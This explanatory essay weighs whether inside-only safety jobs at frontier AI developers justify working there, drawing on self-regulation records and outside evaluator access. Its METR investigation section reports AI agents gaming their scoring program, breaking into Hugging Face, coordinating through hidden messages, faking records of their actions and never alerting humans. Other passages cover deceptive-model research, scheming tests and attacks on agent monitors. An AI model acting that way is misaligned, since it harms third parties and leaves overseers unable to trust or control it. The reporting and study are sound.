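# Whether safety roles that exist only inside AI companies justify working at a frontier developer

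## The decision and the argument behind it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three employ people in safety roles, whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI, ranging from everyday misuse to catastrophes such as an AI system escaping human control. Many people who could fill these roles think the companies are a main source of the danger, because they compete to build ever more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Anyone with this view who is offered a safety role faces a difficult decision, since taking it might lower the risk or help create it.

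Many people face this choice. In November 2026, the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, listed 39 safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. Such jobs appeal to people partly because they believe some of the work exists nowhere else. An inside-only role is a safety role whose work an outsider could not do, even with good access to the company.

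### What people in safety roles do

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes some that its reporter watched at Anthropic in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist, was working on a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, the company's model, with a public goal of giving helpful and harmless answers and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether the deception would survive reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its behaviour. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned him not to assume that it would, since training might remove naive deception because it is inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but said that such a result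 would be hard to interpret, because the team might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

Other staff handle testing and release. They choose which dangerous abilities to test a model for, run the tests, and write the rules for what happens if the results are bad. A company's published version of those rules is called its safety framework. Security staff protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Public policy staff study possible regulation and lobby governments about it. Others share findings about dangers with rival companies and try to agree on common practices, either directly or through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

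Several of these jobs involve promoting self-regulation, which means persuading one's own company, and then its competitors, to adopt rules that no law requires. Suppose an employee drafts a rule that no model goes on sale until biologists have tested whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. The engineers object that the test would delay the next release by two weeks, and she and they agree to run it earlier in training. She then takes the amended draft to the executive who has to approve it, and afterwards tries to persuade her counterpart at a rival company to adopt the same rule. Nearly all of this is persuasion, and it depends on knowing the release schedule and being in the meeting, which is why people so often cite it as work that needs an employee.

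### Five premises

The argument for taking such a job needs five claims to be true.

1. The work reduces risk.
2. Only an insider can do it.
3. This person would do it better than the replacement (whoever the company would have hired instead), by enough to outweigh what they could do elsewhere.
4. What the job gives to capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI models more powerful or more useful, and to the company's reputation costs less than the work gains.
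5. No moral objection rules the job out.

Whether only insiders can do a job is a separate question from whether the job is useful. A rule that only an employee could have written may have no effect when the next release is late. If outsiders could do the work just as well, the job might still do some good, but the candidate could do the same good for an employer that trains no frontier models and avoid the drawbacks in the fourth premise.

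Comparing a candidate with their likely replacement lowers most estimates of what a job is worth, because a candidate slightly better than a strong runner-up adds only the difference between them. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review substantially revised in August 2024, warns against relying too heavily on this point. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another able person probably increases the total amount of work done. This strengthens the case for doing good safety work, but it also weakens the excuse that harmful work would have happened anyway.

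The third and fourth premises can both be true even when the company job is the wrong choice. Suppose a candidate would reduce risk by 10 units more than the replacement would, the side effects of working for the company would offset 4 of those units, and the best outside job is worth 8. Both premises hold, because the candidate's advantage is larger than the value of the outside job and the side effects are smaller than the gain from the work. But the company job is worth only 6 after side effects, so the outside job is better. Nobody has real numbers like these, but a candidate who checks the premises one at a time can miss this problem. The value of the outside job should also be measured against what whoever would otherwise fill it would achieve.

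The moral premise is separate, because someone could accept every calculation of the job's benefits and harms and still think it wrong to work for a company that endangers everyone. Joe Carlsmith separates the two questions in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He writes that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever direction an institution is already moving in, so a person who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. The person's own work can outweigh that harm, but whether it is then permissible to take the job is a further question.

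### Three positions

80,000 Hours concludes that "it's complicated". A job at a frontier developer may be the best option for some of its readers, while other jobs at the same companies could be extremely harmful. The organisation thinks that people in safety roles can reduce risk even when their employer is making the world more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs there, from model-building to marketing, unless the candidate has great trust in the company's leadership. This is stricter than its original advice in 2023, when it thought that many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm. The review relies mostly on expert opinion from three surveys. For one, the organisation approached 22 people, received 11 answers and found a range of views.

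Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but his decision does not depend on that, because a person's work can be worthwhile even at a company that is harmful on balance. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and believes a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to pursue superintelligence with what is known today. He had already accepted the job when he wrote the post setting out these views, and he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so readers may want to give the favourable parts less weight.

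Joe Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now concentrates on policy and communications. In June 2025 he wrote that he always says no when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier developer, and that he gives the same answer about safety research. He credits the companies with some landmark alignment research, but he thinks most of their safety work either makes the next model more useful or provides an excuse for building it, and leaves the hard problem of controlling smarter-than-human systems unsolved. He recommends policy, technical governance or independent research groups instead. He also has an interest in where these people work, since MIRI is on his list of better employers.

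| Premise | 80,000 Hours | Carlsmith | Rogero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work reduces risk | Accepts for many safety roles | Accepts for his own role, with reservations | Denies for most safety work at the companies |
| Only an insider can do it | Accepts in part: access often improves the work | Accepts in part: companies are unusually well placed for some of it | Grants some research advantages, denies that new hires can steer a company |
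| Better than the replacement and than outside work | Depends on the person | Accepts tentatively; much of his doubt lies here | Denies: policy needs people more |
| The costs are smaller than the gains | Accepts for many safety roles, denies for most other jobs | Accepts, with less confidence than he would like | Denies |
| No moral objection | Undecided | Accepts for at least some people | Makes no separate argument; the expected harm is enough |

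None of the three defends the second premise in its strict form. 80,000 Hours and Carlsmith argue that insiders have advantages, namely better models, more computing power and closer contact with decision-makers. Carlsmith comes nearest to the strict version when he lists things that frontier companies are "uniquely and/or unusually well-positioned to do", such as pushing for good industry norms. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing such things at serious commercial cost. This is a large reservation about self-regulation, because the rules that matter most are likely to be expensive.

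Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in May 2026 on *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he thinks much of the disagreement depends on how likely people consider a catastrophe. Those who think it very likely, and alignment research hopeless, see an indefinite pause in AI development as the only solution, and work at the companies does nothing to bring one about. Those who expect development to continue, and humanity probably to survive it, are keener to improve the odds from inside the companies. This explanation fits Rogero well but Carlsmith less well, because Carlsmith took the job even though he considers the danger high and supports restraining AI development. He and Rogero disagree at least as much about whether safety research at the companies can reduce the danger.

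### The advice of 80,000 Hours in 2026

80,000 Hours has not formally changed its position this year. In September its review still listed August 2024 as its last substantial update, with only light edits since, and Todd's short answer in May was again that it's complicated. In July the organisation stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but it announced no new view of AI companies. Its reason for the change, given in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), was that AI with transformative effects could quite plausibly arrive within five years.

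The emphasis has shifted, though. In 2023, 80,000 Hours told people early in their careers that the biggest effect of such a job was probably the skills and contacts they would gain. Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution that such investments count for somewhat less as the time to use them shrinks. By the autumn his colleagues were speaking directly to people who already had the jobs. On 3 November, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin called on staff to object loudly to bad decisions and sometimes to quit. On 30 November, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez passed on advice from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. Zabel names three priorities for most people, including influencing AI companies as employees or outside advocates. She also thinks that, for those already inside, how they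 use their voice might matter more than the rest of their work. Readers of the 2024 review should now give less weight to the job as training and more to what they could get done in the first year.

### One company, two answers

The premises can hold for one job at a company and fail for another, so a person can consistently accept one offer and refuse the other. Suppose a developer offers someone two jobs, one guarding its model weights and one running its communications. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is, and that communications work "very much isn't". Stolen weights are dangerous whoever trained the model. Good publicity helps the company do more of whatever it is doing, so the value of the communications job depends almost entirely on the company's merits.

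Two people who agree about the danger can also make different decisions about staying. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on building Anthropic's frontier models, resigned in 2026 over the risk from AI systems that improve themselves. Parmy Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* recounted that September how Hubinger, by then the company's lead for alignment science, said publicly that he had the same fear, but stayed. Both decisions can be right if building the models adds to the risk and studying how they deceive people reduces it.

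Job titles are a poor guide to whether a role improves safety. "Public policy" sounds like a safety role, but in 2026 it could have meant promoting a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating privately. On Wiblin's reading, the draft would have let the federal government halt a dangerous training run only if the Commerce Secretary proved to a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and it would have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. Anthropic has since said that it will rewrite the part on state law. A person worried about catastrophe might gladly run the company's tests for dangerous abilities but refuse to lobby for that bill. The role can also change during hiring. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting to applicants for risk-reducing jobs that they try out for something else. An applicant who accepts has to work through the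 premises again for the new job.

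## Testing whether the work can only be done inside

Someone with a job offer can test the second premise, that only an insider can do the work, by asking three questions. Does the job require authority to approve a release or write rules that bind the company? Does it require access to unreleased models, computing power or internal records? Does it require enough standing with staff at other companies that they will take a call about a problem they have not made public? If all three answers are no, the work can be done outside the company, and the candidate can look for it elsewhere.

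Authority is the hardest of these to give an outsider, because a company can open its records to a visitor and still make every decision itself. Anthropic allows outside organisations to test its models and check its safety practices, and it likens these assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while an assessor at an AI company is there by invitation. But many employees lack authority too, and the one who drafted the pathogen-testing rule could only try to persuade an executive. A candidate should therefore ask who signs off on decisions and whether anyone in the post has ever delayed a release.

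Access is easier to give outsiders, because a company can grant it by contract. Standing falls somewhere in between. Until the autumn of 2026 Mikita Balesni, a researcher at OpenAI, did what Scripps News describes as "cross-company work" on monitorability, which is how far a model's written reasoning lets people see what it is doing and why. That job suits someone whom researchers at rival companies regard as a colleague and who knows what his own company is willing to do. But outsiders can have standing too, and they have the advantage of not being competitors. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from that access. Any of the four would be very unlikely to give a rival's employee the same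 access.

### Five jobs

| Job | Authority | Access | Standing | Closest outside employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a safety framework | Essential | Useful | Useful | METR |
| Alignment researcher | Rarely needed | Depends on the experiment | Rarely needed | Universities, Redwood Research, Apollo Research |
| Dangerous-capability tester | Only to act on the results | Essential | Rarely needed | METR, Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
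| Security engineer | Essential for repairs | Essential | Rarely needed | The two government institutes, METR |
| Public-policy lead | Essential to speak for the company | Useful | Useful | Think tanks, the two government institutes |

Outsiders already do part of the framework author's job. According to METR's *Updates*, METR described the basic components of such policies in September 2023, and in December 2025 it updated its comparison of the elements that companies' published versions share. But an outside author doesn't get to argue for a text in the meetings where the company decides whether to adopt it. Of the five jobs, this is the one that most plausibly can only be done inside, provided the people who approve the text will listen to the author.

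How much alignment researchers lose by working outside a company varies a great deal. According to 80,000 Hours, a researcher inside may gain better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators, as well as better models and more computing power. Some important experiments need little of this. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, reported on its tests of six frontier models for scheming, which means covertly working towards a goal of their own. Several were capable of it when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. However, a researcher needs to see the training to find out how it produces such behaviour. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a paper that calls for third-party assessments of training runs. A university group can train a small model to deceive and study the result, but it has to guess whether the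 finding holds for a model that only the company can run.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the safety work that outsiders can do most easily. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company supplied the finished model and a version without its usual safeguards. It also shared the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire about risk. The main drawback was that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve what it published. An inside tester cannot publish freely either, but she can see a model earlier and take a bad result directly to the people who decide on release.

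Outsiders can find security flaws in an AI company's systems. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). METR has done similar work on the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's, and in October 2026 METR reported a three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. But only the companies' engineers could fix them, and guarding model weights means controlling accounts, networks and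 machines every day. An engineer who wants to do that work has to be on the staff or be a contractor with the same powers.

A public-policy lead can commit the company to supporting a bill, which no outsider can do, and knows what it would privately accept. Someone who mainly wants good laws may have little need for either advantage. Researchers at think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI can advise legislators, and METR gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 on incidents involving AI agents. Legislators have reason to trust such people more than a lobbyist because, as 80,000 Hours notes, policy staff at AI companies help shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

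### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, then spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits.

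METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on material supplied by OpenAI: about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI also gave METR roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models to help analyse the material, and METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR could not fetch data from the company's systems itself, and it could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. Working at OpenAI would not have given the investigators access to that model, since OpenAI said that it had withdrawn it from its own researchers too.

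The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, had discovered a way to leave messages in a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked mostly to learn how that program worked. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. The investigators found no case of an agent alerting a human.

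Much of this depended on help from employees. For the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. In their draft reports, the investigators pointed out the gaps in this evidence, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. An OpenAI researcher worked with them to confirm that nearly 19 million other entries in the same store were not messages. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions so that METR could check its reconstructed timeline. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, meant a stage of a project, when it was actually part of an agent's name.

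The Indian Express (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, has said he was the company's main technical contact for the investigation. OpenAI dismissed him that autumn, for reasons the two sides dispute. Without such a contact, METR could have read whatever OpenAI handed over, but it would have struggled to learn how the company had chosen the material or what else to ask for. This suggests that helping outsiders investigate the company properly is a role that exists only inside, though it rarely appears in job advertisements. Companies will need more people to do this as they grant more access.

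The outsiders also worked under limits that an internal team might not have faced. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases. METR could do none of these for the main model. It had so little time that it left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk called this AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months of the episode, though in less depth.

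OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed METR to print 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR says the cuts hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also says that its worry about deterring other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls during drafting. An outside investigator who hopes to be invited back has some of the same reasons to be tactful as an employee.

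### Outside access at the end of 2026

By December a few outsiders had far more access than METR had in June. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had desks, company hardware and roughly the same view of internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined cuts, and METR can publicly object to those cuts without revealing what was removed. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

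METR is the only organisation with these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and the company also agreed to outside assessments under that month's White House accord. In November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to OpenAI, they would see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The detailed terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. METR's first assessment covers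 a single large training run. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has six weeks and can't tell the public what it learns about internal-only models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

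Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that Apollo may talk freely only to pre-approved staff. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares OpenAI's terms with METR's October proposal that outside researchers should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

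For a candidate who needs access but not authority, whether a job outside the companies is enough now depends heavily on the employer. One of METR's six places at Anthropic might offer nearly as much information as a staff job there, but a post at a university or a small nonprofit usually will not. The companies also choose their assessors, so an organisation can do excellent work and never be given access. Candidates should ask an outside employer what its current agreements allow, when they end and who will work under them, because Anthropic's terms keep even METR's other staff away from the embedded team's work.

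### What insiders do worse

Some safety work, most clearly independent assessment, suffers when an employee does it. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. An employee could have made the same criticism internally, perhaps with better data, but she could not easily have published it. If she had publicly approved the report instead, outsiders would have had little reason to believe her. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gives protection against blind spots as a reason for using outside testers.

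The same problem affects criticism of an employer. In November METR published the results of about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. So at least one senior insider already held similar views, but the public got the estimate from an outsider. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. He also defended the company's many cuts to METR's report, though he accepted that they made the work harder to check.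 He argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Campaigning for a halt to AI development fits worst with a company job, since the campaigner would be asking governments to stop her employer's main business. Carlsmith replies that insiders can promote restraint too, and there is good evidence for this. After the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing The Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. No outside group could have produced a letter with these signatories. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic and five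 of Anthropic's seven co-founders, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

The signatories, though, are asking for the means to slow down, which is much less than a halt. Signing the letter alongside one's own chief scientist also takes less courage than criticising the company alone. A call for restraint from inside a company does not show the public whether the company is restraining itself. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly, METR was partway through the assessment that found Anthropic was speeding up.

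## The record of self-regulation promoted from inside

Writing a company's safety rules is the job that most plausibly needs an insider, so the case for inside-only roles depends heavily on what such rules have achieved. An employee who drafts a rule on pathogen testing first has to persuade the people who can bind the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework, and the board approves them. The company then publishes the rule, so its staff and the press can hold the company to it. Next, the employee tries to persuade rivals to match the rule, because a rule that only one company follows slows that company down and does nothing about the danger from the others. Finally, an industry body may turn the common practice into a standard, or legislators may make it a legal duty, after which the rule no longer depends on any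 one company's goodwill.

Outsiders can help at every stage except the company's own approval. The company can also easily reverse that approval, because the rule is voluntary. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has gone through every stage, and the company has since withdrawn its most demanding promise.

### Anthropic's policy and the frameworks that followed

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a framework of this kind. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model showed a certain dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher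 ones mostly blank, to fill in later.

The best evidence that the policy worked comes from inside Anthropic. To meet level 3, its engineers built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. In February 2026, it credited the policy with making staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic had published its plans for the classifiers in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, which fits its claim that the policy drove the work, though it might have built them anyway.

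Anthropic also fell short of its rule and loosened it. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The company judged the added risk to be minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, the same month it switched on level 3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. It argued that an attacker was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal one. Each change may have been sensible, but the people who had to meet the rule could also change it.

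Rivals soon published their own frameworks. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and they think many used Anthropic's as a model.

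Anthropic's staff cannot take all the credit for safety frameworks. METR described the basic components in the same month that Anthropic published its own framework, and governments got companies to promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But only insiders could show that a company competing at the frontier would adopt one. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for its AI Act has a similar provision.

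### The end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It separated the measures it would take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its level 3 protections, but it now recommends security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights as a standard for the industry, and no longer promises to meet that standard alone.

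The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives is that the total danger depends on several developers. If a careful company paused while the others carried on, the company with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

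Anthropic also found that its thresholds were hard to apply. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it was hard to persuade them that the risk was high when the company was unsure itself. It also doubted that it could meet the requirements of the higher levels alone, and cited the think tank RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

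Thresholds with burdensome consequences also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. For example, the old policy required a written case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but admitted that the judgement was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The new policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

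Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the rewrite at first. They argued that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and that a company that reports unacceptable risks but releases the model anyway will not provoke the same reaction. They came to accept the rewrite partly because the old commitment was weaker than it looked. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, and the second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomes the honesty, but concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable.

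In defending the rewrite, Anthropic says that it could meet level 3 at reasonable cost, and it kept level 3. It turned the costly requirements into recommendations before they took effect. Carlsmith feared this when he warned against plans that rely on Anthropic making serious commercial sacrifices. The change also shows that people who can write a company's rules can withdraw them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had argued publicly for if-then commitments before he joined the company.

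In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and it publicly grades its progress on non-binding goals. One goal was to build an in-house method that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Public goals can push a company to do difficult work, although Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result itself.

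Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. The company now states in the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where no rule requires it. The July version also clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold for fast AI progress if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady. The February version had promised the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but the July version requires the company to show them to at least 200 employees, so an employee who wants to check the company's reasoning has reason to ask whether she would be among them.

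Anthropic did slow down, nine months after dropping the promise. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, so the pause is evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible.

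The delay is weaker evidence for written rules, because no rule required it and Amodei can end it when he likes. He also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although the same essay recommends 60 to 90 days.

### Sixteen companies and their promises of 2023

Anthropic may be unusual, so it helps to look at promises that many companies made at the same time. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments from the Biden White House, including promises to test models, share information about dangers and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the wording of the commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a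 programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three indicators in that category.

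Only Google and the start-up Inflection had published enough to show that they gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI and Anthropic did not earn the point for this, despite their high total scores. Outsiders can't easily tell how much authority a safety team has, even at the companies that disclose most.

Scores like these measure what companies disclose, so they can understate or overstate what companies do. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't report what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. The commitment on labelling AI-generated sound and images averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no such products automatically got full marks. Meta earned a point for protecting children through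 its work with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour, since a company could already have been doing the same things.

An employee can find out much that the scorers could not, such as whether the insider-threat programme exists, who runs it and whether it predates the promise. Persuading her company to publish this evidence is a modest form of self-regulation, but it requires an insider and has few drawbacks. Wang and colleagues think most companies could disclose more without harming their security or their profits.

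### Agreements between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which developers coordinate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks, partly to help members keep their voluntary commitments. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The six members took the top six places in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This could mean that the Forum improves its members' conduct, or just that companies already inclined to disclose more chose to join.

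Some safety practices, such as keeping models' written reasoning monitorable, need several companies to act together. A model's reasoning is useful to a monitor only while it reflects what the model is doing. New training methods might produce better models whose reasoning is hidden or unreadable, and a company that rejects such methods could fall behind one that adopts them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several frontier developers and outside groups asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

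The paper gives only weak support to the case for inside-only roles, because its two lead authors worked outside the companies at the time, Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later went to OpenAI, and by the end of autumn 2026 neither was still doing this work there. Their experience suggests that a researcher's standing with colleagues at rival companies can depend more on the person than on the job. The paper's recommendations are also not binding. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, includes monitorability in a review of 20 ways to govern AI systems in use, and warns that even existing tools can be relied on only if the company running the model cooperates.

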